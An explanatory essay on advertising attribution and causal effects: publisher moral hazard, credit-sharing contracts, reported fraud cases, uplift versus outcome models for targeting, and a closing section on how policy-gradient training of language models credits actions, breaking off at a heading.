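Publishers, the websites and apps that sell ad space, also earn more when advertisers credit them with more sales. They usually know more about their users than advertisers do. A news site may see that a reader has spent an hour on hiking articles, but privacy laws, technical limits or its own commercial interests often keep it from telling advertisers.

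Publishers don't have to accept the highest bid. *Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) explains that they adjust bids using their own data before ranking them. A publisher can therefore influence which users see an ad, and the advertiser then judges the publisher by the credited sales from those users. Economists call this moral hazard, because the advertiser pays for a choice it can't observe.

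### An example with two kinds of user

Huang's example has two equally large groups of users. Users in group A always buy, with or without the ad. Users in group B buy half the time if they see the ad and never buy otherwise. Only the publisher can tell the groups apart. The publisher's ad is always the last one before a purchase, so last-touch attribution credits it with every sale to someone who saw it. The advertiser aims to pay $4 per sale, so its next bid is $4 times the credited conversion rate.

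The last column of the table shows what the advertiser would bid if it multiplied $4 by the lift, measured by randomly holding out some of the users the publisher chose.

| Users who see the ad | Credited conversion rate | Next bid, from credit | Next bid, from lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 100% | $4 | $0 |
| A and B | 75% | $3 | $1 |
| B only | 50% | $2 | $2 |

The ad influences only B, but the publisher gets the highest bid by showing it only to A.

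A statistical model without a holdout could make this worse, because the publisher's choice of audience confounds the comparison between people who saw the ad and people who didn't. If only A sees the ad, everyone who saw it buys and nobody else does, so a simple comparison puts the lift at 100 percentage points when the true lift is zero. If only B sees it, the same comparison gives −50 points when the true lift is +50.

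Nobody at the publisher has to plan this. Huang notes that it can result from ordinary software that maximises the publisher's long-term revenue.

Companies that bid on advertisers' behalf have a similar incentive, since seeking lift raises their costs but not their fees. *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising* (Frick, Belo and Telang, 2023) describes a retargeting experiment with 208,538 people in which the bidding platform targeted likely buyers. The researchers found no evidence that the ads worked better on these buyers, and they estimated that the platform's choices reduced the advertiser's profit. If likely buyers had also responded most to the ads, the platform and the advertiser would have wanted the same audience.

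### Turning repeated bids into a contract

Repeated bidding is hard to analyse because each ad a publisher shows today can affect its later bids. Huang's main step is to prove that, once bids have settled, the publisher has the same incentives and income as under a contract for a single period. For rules such as last touch, the contract pays the publisher for each ad it shows:

payment = (1 − η) × b + η × (b / r) × credit

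Here b is the settled bid, r is the credited conversion rate, and credit is the publisher's share of the sale, or zero if there is no sale. The weight η (eta) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the publisher cares more about future income and when bids respond more strongly to credit.

Suppose the publisher in the example shows the ad to both groups and the bid settles at $3. Then r is 75% and b / r is $4. If the publisher values future income as much as present income, η is 1, and the contract pays only for credited sales, at $4 each. Showing the ad is worth $4 to the publisher for A and $2 for B. If another advertiser offers $2.20 for either user, the publisher gives B's ad space to that advertiser and keeps showing the first ad to A.

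A publisher that cares half as much about the next period as about the current one has an η of 0.5. It values A at $3.50 and B at $2.50, so it continues to show the ad to both. In this example, looking further ahead makes the publisher serve the advertiser worse.

### Paying only when one publisher showed the ad

Huang then looks for the contract that earns the advertiser the most. Under certain assumptions, that contract pays a publisher for a sale only if no other publisher showed the buyer the ad.

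The reason is publishers' opportunity costs, which are mainly what other advertisers would pay for the same space. Sales aside, suppose an advertiser wants a publisher to show its ad to every user whose space is worth up to 10 cents to others. If it pays 10 cents per ad, it overpays for users whose space is worth only 1 cent.

Now suppose a second publisher also shows the ad to half of the 10-cent users and 80% of the 1-cent users, because space that is cheap on one site tends to be cheap on the other. The advertiser could instead pay the first publisher 20 cents, but only when it alone showed the ad. The expected payment is still 10 cents for a 10-cent user, but only 4 cents for a 1-cent user. The first publisher still shows the same ads, and the advertiser saves 6 cents on each 1-cent user.

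This works only if opportunity costs at different publishers tend to rise and fall together. If the costs were unrelated, the second publisher would be equally likely to show the ad to both kinds of user, and the saving would disappear. If they moved in opposite directions, Huang shows that the best contract would pay only when every publisher had shown the ad. Tying payment to a sale requires further assumptions, chiefly that users whose ad space is more expensive are at least as likely to buy as other users.

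To test the assumptions, Huang ran a seven-day experiment with random bids in 2023, working with an online service company and two large publishers. The data covered 117,905 people who visited both sites. The correlation between the publishers' opportunity costs, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.24, which Huang calls weak to medium. Purchases were too rare to analyse, so Huang counted visits to the company's website as conversions.

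Huang used these data to simulate the advertiser's return (profit divided by spending) under different payment rules, each with the same budget.

| Payment rule | Simulated return |
|---|---|
| Pay only a publisher that alone showed the ad | 147% |
| First touch | 123% |
| Last touch | 121% |
| Linear | 110% |
| Shapley value | 110% |
| Causal credit | 110% |
| Fixed price per ad shown | 109% |
| Fixed price per conversion, to every publisher that showed the ad | 105% |

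In the simulation, the best rule's return is about 20% to 40% higher than the other rules' returns. No publisher worked under this rule, and the simulation treats the estimates from one week of data as exact and assumes that other advertisers don't change their bids. In practice, the advertiser would have to track each user across publishers to know which other publishers had shown them the ad.

### Why more accurate credit gave a lower return

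Surprisingly, Shapley and causal credit, which are meant to measure each ad's contribution, did worse than giving all the credit to the first or last ad.

Huang's conversion rates show how this can happen. Among people who visited publisher 1 and then publisher 2, the conversion rate was 0.589% for those who saw both ads, 0.209% for those who saw only the first publisher's ad, 0.192% for those who saw only the second's, and zero for those who saw neither. The table uses these rates to divide the credit for the 58.9 conversions expected from 10,000 people who saw both ads.

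| Rule | Credit to publisher 1 | Credit to publisher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal credit | 39.7 | 38.0 |
| Shapley value | 30.3 | 28.6 |
| First touch | 58.9 | 0 |
| Last touch | 0 | 58.9 |
| Pay only a publisher that alone showed the ad | 0 | 0 |

Causal credit assigns each publisher the conversions that would be lost without its ad. The two ads worked better together than separately, so these credits add up to more than the total conversions the ads caused. Both publishers therefore earn a lot from users who saw both ads, even though ad space for these users tends to be cheap.

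Under last touch, publisher 1 gets credit only if publisher 2 doesn't show the ad, which is also the condition for paying publisher 1 in Huang's best contract. Under first touch, publisher 2 gets credit only if publisher 1 doesn't show the ad, which matches the contract's condition for paying publisher 2.

An advertiser with an accurate measure knows how much an ad added. But the advertiser also has to pay the publisher enough to show the ad, and not much more, and the ad's contribution is a poor guide to that amount.

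Huang's simulation, however, leaves out people like user A, who would have converted anyway. None of the 5,740 people who saw neither ad visited the company's website, so the simulation sets the baseline rate to zero. The simulated gains come from paying less for ad space, not from avoiding such people. In a retargeting campaign with a high baseline, an accurate estimate of lift could be worth much more, and the ranking might change. Huang's best contract would also still pay a publisher for showing the ad to A, as long as no other publisher showed A an ad.

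Berman (2018), in *Beyond the Last Touch*, finds the opposite: Shapley credit is more profitable for the advertiser than last touch. In Berman's model, publishers know no more than advertisers and show whichever ad wins the auction, so credit affects how much an advertiser bids but not which users a publisher picks. Under these conditions, last touch leads the advertiser to buy too many ads. Berman also concentrates on cases where a second ad adds less than the first, whereas in Huang's data it adds more.

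Yet Berman agrees that a more accurate measure is not always more profitable, because bids and prices change when an advertiser adopts it. In some cases, Shapley credit leaves the advertiser and both publishers worse off. Neither model shows which rule is best in general, but Huang's more closely resembles a market where publishers can choose the audience.

### Competing for the last click

A company can also gain credit by changing the record of what happened. An, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Last-Click* that many advertisers now rely on ad platforms' own reports of click times. Earlier systems sent each click through an independent company that recorded the time.

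Suppose a user clicks one platform's ad at 10:40 and another's at 10:50, then buys at 11:00. If the first platform reports its click 15 minutes late, the click appears to have happened at 10:55, and the platform gets the credit. If it waits 25 minutes, the report arrives after the sale, and the platform gets no credit. Platforms don't know when a user will buy, so they have to weigh the risk of reporting too early against the risk of reporting too late.

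An and colleagues prove that when two similar platforms both delay reporting their clicks, last-click attribution may identify the true last click only 34% of the time. They propose a rule that ignores the time a platform reports for its own click, provided the report arrives before the sale. The rule instead assigns credit using the other platforms' reports and the usual timing of clicks, so a platform gains nothing by waiting. With two similar platforms, it identifies the true last click at least 75% of the time. This makes the record more accurate, but the last click may still have had no effect on the sale.

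A lawsuit over Honey, a PayPal browser extension that searches for discount codes for online shoppers, concerns the same kind of credit. Bloggers and video creators earn commissions by linking to shops. They allege that Honey replaces their identification code with PayPal's at checkout, according to Hello Partner's *PayPal Wins Dismissal of Influencer Lawsuit Over Honey's Alleged Cookie Stuffing*. PayPal replied that Honey follows industry rules, "including last-click attribution", as quoted by Net Influencer.

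A federal judge dismissed the complaint in November 2025 because it didn't show that the creators' contracts entitled them to the commissions, as Bloomberg Government's *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025) reports. In June 2026 the court allowed an amended complaint to proceed, according to Mealey's *Judge Refuses To Dismiss Class Suit Accusing PayPal Of 'Stealing' Commissions* (2026), but the allegations remain unproven.

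### Credit without an ad

In an affiliate programme, a company pays other websites a commission for sending it customers. Brian Dunning's company received about $5.2 million in commissions from eBay's affiliate programme between May 2006 and June 2007. According to a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen-Month Prison Term For Defrauding eBay*, some of that money came from "cookie stuffing".

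Dunning offered two free tools that people could add to their own web pages. When someone visited such a page, hidden code placed a cookie with his company's ID number in the visitor's browser. The visitor didn't click an eBay ad or see anything from eBay. If she bought something on eBay within a set period, eBay paid Dunning's company a commission.

The *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2014) says eBay paid for traffic that Dunning "had done nothing to deliver". He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and received 15 months in prison. For sentencing, both sides agreed that the fraud accounted for between $200,000 and $400,000 of the commissions, but they negotiated this range rather than measuring it.

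The scheme earned money entirely from sales that would have happened without it. If 100,000 browsers receive the cookie and 2% of their owners buy something anyway, the affiliate gets credit for 2,000 sales it did not cause. A famous company with many regular customers is therefore an especially profitable target.

Fraud in app advertising can work the same way. In click flooding, an ad network reports huge numbers of false clicks and waits for some of those users to install the app on their own. AdExchanger reports that Uber alleged in a lawsuit that most of the installs credited to Phunware, a mobile advertising company, came from click flooding. Phunware had sued Uber first, in a dispute over $3.09 million in unpaid work, according to Marketing Dive. They settled in October 2020 for $6 million, with Phunware to pay $4.5 million and its insurer to pay the rest, according to Benzinga's *Phunware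 In 8-K Discloses On Oct. 9, Co. Entered Settlement Agreement* (2020). The settlement doesn't establish that Uber's allegations were true.

In a separate complaint against other ad networks, Uber said that when it suspended the ads in March 2017, its total installs barely fell. AdExchanger reports that unpaid installs rose by almost exactly as much as credited installs dropped. This suggests that the ads had little effect, but it doesn't by itself prove fraud. eBay saw a similar substitution when it stopped advertising on its own name, even though the clicks on those ads were genuine.

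### Platforms that measure the ads they sell

Google and Meta sell ads and provide many of the tools that advertisers use to judge those ads. Both companies benefit when the tools show high returns, and advertisers can't inspect the auctions or most of the user data behind the figures.

Berman suggests another reason why large publishers offer free attribution tools. An advertiser that buys ads on several sites bids cautiously when each additional ad has less effect, and the most popular publisher loses the most revenue as a result. Better information from these tools can lead the advertiser to bid more.

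Meta argues that simple attribution gives it too little credit. PPC Land (2025) describes a Meta white paper based on 307 studies by 54 advertisers, in which the median advertiser undervalued Meta's ads by 31%. At that rate, if experiments show that the ads caused 1,000 sales, rule-based attribution would credit them with 690. Meta therefore recommends multiplying such figures by at least 1.45.

This is plausible, since last-click rules miss sales to people who saw an ad without clicking it. But the figure comes from a company that gains if advertisers accept it, and a median from 54 advertisers may not apply to others. An advertiser would also count some sales twice if it raised Meta's figures without lowering those of the channels previously credited with those sales.

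Meta's paper ranks randomised experiments highest, including those run with Meta's Conversion Lift tool, and doesn't recommend relying on attribution alone. Meta now offers a setting that uses such experiments to guide ad delivery. Platforms can also argue that they are best placed to run these tests, since methods such as ghost ads require access to the auction. They can argue, too, that experiments on their systems have often found only modest effects.

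An earlier version of Berman's paper proposed that advertisers require publishers to run experiments to prove that their ads work. Advertisers would still have to trust publishers to assign users fairly and report the results. Regional tests like eBay's require less trust, because advertisers can choose where to stop their ads and count the sales in their own records.

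## When is it good enough to predict the outcome instead of the effect?

Subscription companies often use a model to predict which customers are about to cancel, then send those customers an offer to stay. Bidding systems similarly target people who are likely to buy. In both cases the model predicts an outcome, but the company wants to know how much its action would change that outcome.

### Customers who are about to leave

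*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two field experiments to show that the customers at the highest risk of leaving are often not the best ones to contact. It also compared choosing customers by risk with choosing them by lift, the amount by which contact increases a customer's chance of staying. According to Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, choosing by lift kept more customers in simulations on data from both a wireless provider and a membership organisation.

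Randomised data make such simulations possible. Among the customers any rule would pick, some received the offer by chance and others didn't, so an analyst can compare the two groups without running a new experiment.

Suppose a phone company has four kinds of customer, with 1,000 of each, and can afford to contact only 1,000 people.

| Customers | Leave without an offer | Leave with an offer | Kept by the offer |
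|---|---|---|---|
| Moving abroad | 600 | 590 | 10 |
| Unhappy about the price | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Content | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Have forgotten they subscribe | 100 | 140 | −40 |

If a company targets its offers using a model that accurately predicts who will leave, every offer goes to people moving abroad, and the offers keep ten of them. The same offers would have kept 100 of the customers who were unhappy about the price. An offer does harm when it goes to customers who don't use the service, because it reminds them that they are paying for it.

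Two papers on retention messages report harm of this kind. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describes a company that contacted every customer whose retention score, a prediction of how likely they were to stay, was below 0.391. A randomised experiment showed that customers with very low scores responded badly to the messages. A new rule based on lift contacted only 6.47% of customers and achieved a retention rate 2.35% higher, in relative terms, than the old rule. Some of that gain may come simply from contacting fewer people. *Segment Discovery* (2024) reports that messages had almost no effect on customers with scores above 0.6 and tended to drive away those with lower scores.

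The way a company judges its retention team can create a second problem. *ML Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (Shteingart, Parush and colleagues, 2022) describes a team judged by how many of the customers it contacts stay. Such a team does best by contacting "sure things", who would have stayed anyway. In the example above, it would choose the content customers and report that 95% of them stayed, although none stayed because of the offers. The team would get credit for these customers, just as an ad can get credit for conversions it did not cause.

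### Recommendations that people would have followed anyway

Online shops face the same question when they judge their recommendations. If a woman looking at winter gloves clicks on a recommended hat, the shop credits the recommendation with her visit to the hat's page. But she may have wanted a hat as well, and would have searched for one without the recommendation.

In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) estimated how often this happens on Amazon. They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million Bing Toolbar users who had agreed to share their history. Codes in Amazon's web addresses showed how a visitor had reached each page, so the researchers could separate clicks on recommendations from visits through search or browsing.

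They looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level. If a product gets many new visitors for reasons unrelated to the product recommended beside it, any additional clicks on the recommendation are visits that it caused. The causal click rate is then

causal click rate = additional clicks on recommendations / additional visits to the product

Suppose a tent's product page normally gets 100 visits a week, and 12 of those visitors click on a recommended camping stove. A newspaper then mentions the tent, which brings 400 more visits and 12 more clicks. The causal click rate is 12 / 400, or 3%. At that rate, the recommendation causes at most three of the 12 clicks in an ordinary week, and at least nine come from people who wanted a stove anyway.

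This reasoning fails if the event also makes people want the second product. When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, viewers may also have become interested in his earlier ones, which Amazon recommended on the new book's page. Sharma and colleagues therefore discarded a jump if direct visits to any of the recommended products varied too much in the preceding week or on the day of the jump. About 4,300 jumps passed this check.

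The causal click rate in these cases was about 3%, and the researchers concluded that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. The 75% is a minimum because the calculation applies the 3% rate to all of a product's ordinary visitors, including those who already wanted the second product.

The estimate still depends on whether people who arrive during a jump behave like ordinary visitors. Someone who comes for one book after seeing it on television may be less likely to look at others. If so, recommendations normally cause more visits than the method suggests. The records also didn't include purchases, and the estimate covers only Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" lists.

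Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some support. A Latin American shopping site randomly showed or withheld recommendations for 600,000 users, and the recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. On Amazon, about 30% of product page views came from recommendations. If the recommendations caused a quarter of those views, they increased total views by about 8%, which is within the experiment's range.

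### Paying for resolved cases

The same confusion can affect how much a buyer pays when the price depends on results. Suppose a company sells an AI system that answers customers' questions and charges a shop $1 for each resolved case. The contract counts a case as resolved if the customer leaves the chat without asking for a person. Of 1,000 customers, 600 do so, and the shop pays $600.

Suppose 100 of the 600 gave up with their problem unsolved. Suppose also that the shop sends another 1,000 customers, chosen at random, to its old help pages, and 200 of them solve their problem there. The AI system has solved 500 problems where the help pages would have solved 200, so the shop is paying $2 for each additional solution. To learn this, the shop would have to keep a holdout group and ask customers in both groups afterwards whether their problem was solved.

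### Why a decision may not need the exact effect

A company may not always need to predict lift. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that it can make good decisions with a poor estimate of the effect, or with no estimate at all.

Suppose a firm wants to send an offer to each customer whose chance of buying would rise by at least one percentage point as a result. If the offer would raise one customer's chance by 3 points, an estimate of 10 points is badly wrong but leads to the right decision, while an estimate of 0.8 points is much closer but leads to the wrong one. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. If the firm can afford only 1,000 offers, it doesn't even need to estimate the increase, because any score that ranks the right 1,000 people at the top will do.

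*A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to choosing Spotify playlists that people would listen to for longer. Models trained to make the right choice did better than models trained to estimate effects, even with more than half a billion observations. But both kinds of model used data on how people responded to different playlists. The more surprising claim is that a model of the outcome alone, with no data on what the action does, can sometimes choose better than a model of the effect.

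### How a precise estimate of the wrong quantity can rank people better

Suppose the boot shop can afford to advertise to only one of two groups, hikers or commuters.

| | Buy without the ad (p0) | Buy with the ad (p1) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikers | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.4 points |
| Commuters | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points |

The shop should choose the hikers, but it doesn't know these figures. It runs an experiment with 10,000 people from each group and shows the ad to half of each. It can then rank the groups by estimated lift, or by baseline rate, which it estimates using only the people who didn't see the ad.

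The baseline rates differ by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.24 points, so the shop would rank the groups wrongly by baseline rate in about one in 50,000 experiments. The lifts differ by only 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.36, so the estimated lift puts the commuters first in 29% of experiments.

The groups are harder to rank by lift because lift is the difference between two estimates, and the errors of both add to its uncertainty. The gap between the groups is also only a fifth as large for lift as for the baseline rate. To rank the groups correctly by lift 95% of the time, the shop would need about 175,000 people instead of 20,000.

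The baseline rate is a biased estimate of lift with low variance, meaning it would change little if the shop repeated the experiment. The estimated lift is unbiased but has high variance. *Causal Classification* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2022) shows mathematically that the variance can cause more wrong decisions than the bias.

The baseline rate succeeds here because the group that buys more also responds more. If the lifts were reversed, with 0.2 points for hikers and 0.4 for commuters, ranking by the baseline rate would almost always pick the wrong group, and more data would make that mistake more certain. Ranking by estimated lift would still be right 71% of the time. With this experiment, the shop should rely on the baseline rate only if it is more than 71% sure that the group more likely to buy is also easier to persuade.

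That figure depends on the size of the effect. If the ad tripled purchases in both groups, the lifts would be 4 and 2 points, and the same 20,000 people would be enough to rank the groups correctly more than 99.9% of the time. The shop would then have no reason to risk using the baseline rate instead. Most ads have much smaller effects. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) mention in *The Amenability Framework* that a campaign might influence only 200 or 300 people out of every 100,000.

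### When biased data help and when they hurt

Fernández-Loría and Provost extend the argument to models that estimate lift from confounded data. Companies usually have far more records from past targeting than from experiments, so an estimate from those records can be precise even though biased.

Suppose a sale earns the shop $40 and an ad costs 8 cents, so the ad pays for itself if the lift is above 0.2 percentage points. The true lift is 0.4 points in one group of customers and 0.1 in another, so the shop should buy the ad only for the first. The table shows how often it would buy the ad for each group if it relied on a small experiment with a standard error of 0.3 points, or on one of three biased models with a standard error of 0.05.

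| Estimate | Buys the ad with a lift of 0.4 | Buys the ad with a lift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiment, no bias | 75% | 37% |
| Model that is 0.30 points too low | 2% | 0% |
| Model that is 0.15 points too low | 84% | 0% |
| Model that is 0.40 points too high | 100% | 100% |

In both cases, the model that is 0.15 points too low leads to better decisions than the experiment. The model that is too high looks perfect for the first group, but it also leads to buying an ad that loses money.

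Fernández-Loría and Provost say that bias is most likely to help when it is larger for people with larger effects, because it then pushes their estimates further above the threshold. Past targeting in advertising usually makes ads look too effective, as in the last row, so a company would have to hope that the overestimate is concentrated among people worth targeting. It can't tell from the biased records alone whether it is. The Facebook experiments are discouraging, since the models' errors differed widely even between campaigns with similar true effects.

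### The test on Criteo's data

Fernández-Loría and Provost used data from the advertising company Criteo to show that predicting outcomes can work better in practice than predicting effects. Criteo had shown ads to a randomly chosen 85% of almost 14 million users and withheld them from the rest. The data included 11 facts about each user and whether they converted.

The researchers trained two decision trees, models that repeatedly split users into smaller groups by their characteristics. One was a causal tree, which looks for groups with different lifts. It was trained on users from both parts of the experiment. The other was an ordinary tree that predicted who would convert without an ad. It was trained only on the 15% of users who hadn't seen one, so it had much less data and no information about how anyone responded to advertising.

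Each tree then ranked the 20% of users held out for testing. Because the ads were assigned at random, the researchers could estimate the total conversions from showing the ad to any given share of users at the top of each ranking. At every share, the ordinary tree's ranking led to at least as many estimated conversions as the causal tree's.

The model gave its highest rankings to the users most likely to buy without the ad, the kind of customer on whom eBay wasted its money. Fernández-Loría and Provost explain that in these data, the characteristics that predicted conversions also predicted how much the ad helped, and that conversions were easier to learn than the ad's effect because the signal was stronger.

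This is good evidence that an outcome model can rank people well, but a single causal tree is a weak baseline. Other methods or more data might have reversed the result, and Fernández-Loría and Provost accept that, in theory, the causal tree should do better with enough data. In the test at Yahoo, bidding by lift did better than bidding by predicted outcome.

Fernández-Loría and Provost also cite an estimate that recommendations account for 35% of purchases on Amazon and 75% of viewing on Netflix, as evidence that outcome models can be effective. These figures are weak evidence because they credit recommendations with everything people reach through them, and most of the recommendation clicks that Sharma and colleagues studied would probably have happened anyway. A better example is an A/B test at a telecommunications company, in which a model that predicted which customers would leave helped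 raise those customers' top-up rate by more than 50%. The test shows that the campaign worked, though choosing customers by lift might have worked better.

### When likely buyers are also persuadable

Whether an outcome model ranks people correctly depends on how the baseline rate and the lift vary together. Fernández-Loría and Loría analyze this relationship using "amenability", their term for a person's tendency to respond to an action. In advertising, they argue, amenability depends largely on interest in the product. People with no interest won't buy even at a steep discount, and people who have already decided to buy don't need persuading, so the best targets are the most interested people who are still undecided.

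A common model of consumer choice gives the same pattern. Suppose an ad raises everyone's odds of buying by 20%, where the odds are the chance of buying divided by the chance of not buying.

| Baseline rate | With the ad | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 11.8% | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 54.5% | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 91.5% | 1.5 points |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 points |

Lift rises with the baseline rate up to 50%, then falls. For most products, only a few people in 100 buy in a given week, so nearly everyone is in the part of the table where people who are more likely to buy are also easier to persuade. Fernández-Loría and Loría give the example of a product that fewer than 1% of consumers buy, where even the people with the highest scores have only a 10% chance of buying. An advertiser selling such a product could reasonably rank people by predicted chance of purchase.

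The pattern depends on the ad changing everyone's odds by the same proportion. eBay's search ads did not do this, since they had no effect on regular customers, even though few of those customers were certain to buy on a given day. By contrast, Fernández-Loría and Provost cite evidence from retailers that marketing often has its largest effect on customers who spend a lot, which would favour an outcome model.

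In retention, the usual practice is to contact the customers with the lowest scores, but the experiments found that this could make them leave sooner. The same assumption would also justify this practice, because most customers are likely to stay and so fall in the lower half of the table, where lift is larger for people who are less certain to stay. But an offer that reminds people to cancel lowers their odds of staying, and an outcome model can't learn this from customers who never received an offer. Fernández-Loría and Provost name retention as a case where outcome models have done poorly because negative effects matter.

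A company can check which situation it is in without training an uplift model. It can sort customers by predicted outcome, randomly withhold the action from some people in the top and bottom halves, and compare the lift in the two halves. This takes fewer people than estimating a separate lift for every kind of customer, because each lift is averaged over half the customers. Fernández-Loría and Provost similarly note that companies usually need much less data to evaluate a targeting model than to train one on effects. They recommend using experiments to judge any targeting rule, including one based on an outcome model.

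Some organisations can't run even that check. Fernández-Loría and Loría mention a company that can contact only 1% of its customers, and a government agency that may not be free to hand out subsidies at random. Such organisations can either rank people by predicted outcome or not rank them at all. The best they can do is ask whether interest, need or habit plausibly makes the people with the likelier outcomes more responsive to the intervention.

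### Deciding how much to spend

A company can rank customers correctly and still advertise to too many of them. Suppose the boot shop's outcome model predicts that 2.4% of hikers and 1.2% of commuters will buy if they see the ad. At $40 per sale, the shop would value the ad at 96 cents for a hiker and 48 cents for a commuter, when it is really worth 16 cents and 8 cents. The ranking is correct, but if the ad costs 12 cents, the shop's software will buy ads for both groups when it should buy them only for hikers.

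Measuring the average lift can sometimes correct this. With equal numbers of hikers and commuters, the average lift is 0.3 points and the average p1 is 1.8%, so one sixth of the predicted sales are incremental. Multiplying each prediction by one sixth gives exactly the right values, 16 cents and 8 cents. Measuring the average lift also takes a ninth as many people as measuring the difference between the two groups' lifts with the same t-statistic.

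The correction is exact only because lift is one sixth of p1 in both groups. If the ad had no effect on commuters, the average lift would be 0.2 points. The shop would then value the ad at about 11 cents for a hiker and 5 cents for a commuter. At a price of 12 cents, it would turn down an ad for hikers that was worth buying. So outcome and effect must be more closely linked when predictions are used to set bids than when they are used only to rank people. Fernández-Loría and Provost warn that choosing the people with the largest lifts may be wrong when it costs more to reach some people than others.

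Discounts complicate matters further, because a company pays for them only when a customer buys. Haupt and Lessmann (2021), in *Targeting Customers Under Response-Dependent Costs*, show that the most profitable rule then requires both the lift and p1. If the shop sends a coupon that takes $10 off a pair of boots, and a full-price sale earns $40, the expected gain is

gain = $40 × lift − $10 × p1

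The second term includes the discount for people who would have paid full price.

| | p0 | p1 | Additional profit from sales | Cost of discounts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional visitor | 10% | 15% | $2.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Regular customer | 30% | 36% | $2.40 | $3.60 | −$1.20 |

The regular customer has the higher predicted outcome and the larger lift, so ranking by either would send the coupon to the person on whom the shop loses money. *Uplift Modeling for Multiple Treatments with Cost Optimization* (Zhao and Harinen, 2019) describes how Uber's software chooses among several offers with different costs by predicting the net value of each. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* (Lemmens and Gupta, 2020) trains a model on the profit that a retention offer adds for each customer and calculates how many customers to contact. In two field experiments, this approach led to significantly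 more profitable campaigns than competing models.

Outcome models are still useful for these decisions. Haupt and Lessmann tested their rule on a coupon campaign at an online shop and found that accounting for the discount's expected cost substantially increased profit, whether they combined that cost with a separate lift for each customer or with one average lift for everyone.

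## Does the problem arise when language models and agents are trained by reinforcement?

The boot shop's bidder overvalued its ads even when it chose at random whether to show each user an ad, because its reward left out the sales that happened without one. Language models also make random choices during reinforcement training, but the training usually scores the finished task, regardless of how the model did it. In simple cases, scoring the task this way is enough to prevent the same error.

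### How policy-gradient training works

A language model writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of probabilities. Its policy is the rule that turns the text so far into those probabilities. Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy in four steps:

1. The model attempts a task, making random choices along the way.
2. A grader scores the result, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
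3. The training program subtracts a baseline, usually an estimate of the score the model gets on average.
4. If the remainder is positive, the program makes the choices in that attempt more likely. If it is negative, the program makes them less likely.

The formula is

average update = average of (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where s is the situation, a is the action the model took, π(a | s) is the probability its policy gave that action, R is the score and b is the baseline. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the action more likely.

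Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version, takes the baseline from other attempts at the same problem. *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university lecture, describes a typical recipe in which the model makes 16 to 64 attempts at each problem. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 12 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all 16 are correct, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

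### Why success that would have come anyway cancels

Suppose a model makes a single decision, to act or not to act, and acts with probability q. The task succeeds with probability p1 if it acts and p0 if it doesn't. With no baseline, a success after acting pushes the log-odds of acting up by 1 − q, and a success after not acting pushes them down by q. A failure changes nothing. On average,

push towards acting = q × p1 × (1 − q) − (1 − q) × p0 × q = q(1 − q)(p1 − p0)

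Reinforcement training makes the model more likely to take an action by an amount equal to the difference in success rate with and without the action, multiplied by a factor that depends only on how often the model takes it. If a task succeeds 92% of the time with the action and 90% without it, the update is proportional to the difference of 2 percentage points rather than to the 92% success rate.

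Suppose a coding agent reads the manual before 80% of its tasks and starts coding straight away on the other 20%. It succeeds 90% of the time with each approach.

| | How often | Success rate | Push per success | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the manual | 80% | 90% | +0.2 | +0.144 |
| Start coding | 20% | 90% | −0.8 | −0.144 |

Four times as many successes occur after the agent reads the manual as after it skips it, but each one changes the policy a quarter as much and in the opposite direction, so the net change is zero. An attribution report would have credited reading the manual with 80% of the successes.

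The pushes cancel on average with or without a baseline, because subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the action adds as much push one way as the other. The baseline does reduce the noise. With a baseline of 0.9, a success moves the policy only a ninth as far as a failure, and the variance of the push falls to a tenth of its value without one.

Individual updates can still be wrong by chance. If the agent makes ten attempts, five in each of two ways, the two ways will have different numbers of successes in 54% of such groups, and the update will favour whichever happened to do better. Over many groups, these errors go in both directions.

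The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same process in terms borrowed from population genetics. Under GRPO, the odds of a behaviour grow according to how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. The report used this advantage, together with how common each behaviour was beforehand, to predict how behaviours would change during reinforcement training. A behaviour that earns no more reward than its alternatives should spread only by chance.

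Confounding is also absent here, even if the coding agent reads the manual mostly on hard tasks, because the formula compares actions taken in the same situation s, which includes everything the agent has seen. Given s, only a random draw determines what the agent does. Each attempt is therefore a small randomised experiment, as long as the current policy makes the choice and the score counts success whichever action the agent took. Each of the two faults in bidding broke one of those conditions.

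The experiment becomes less informative as the policy settles on one choice. When the agent reads the manual 99% of the time, the factor q(1 − q) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 when it reads it half the time. A useless habit can therefore persist for a long time. Even a small penalty for reading would eventually discourage the habit, but the agent would have to skip the manual sometimes to learn that skipping earns more reward.

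### When the reward counts only the agent's own successes

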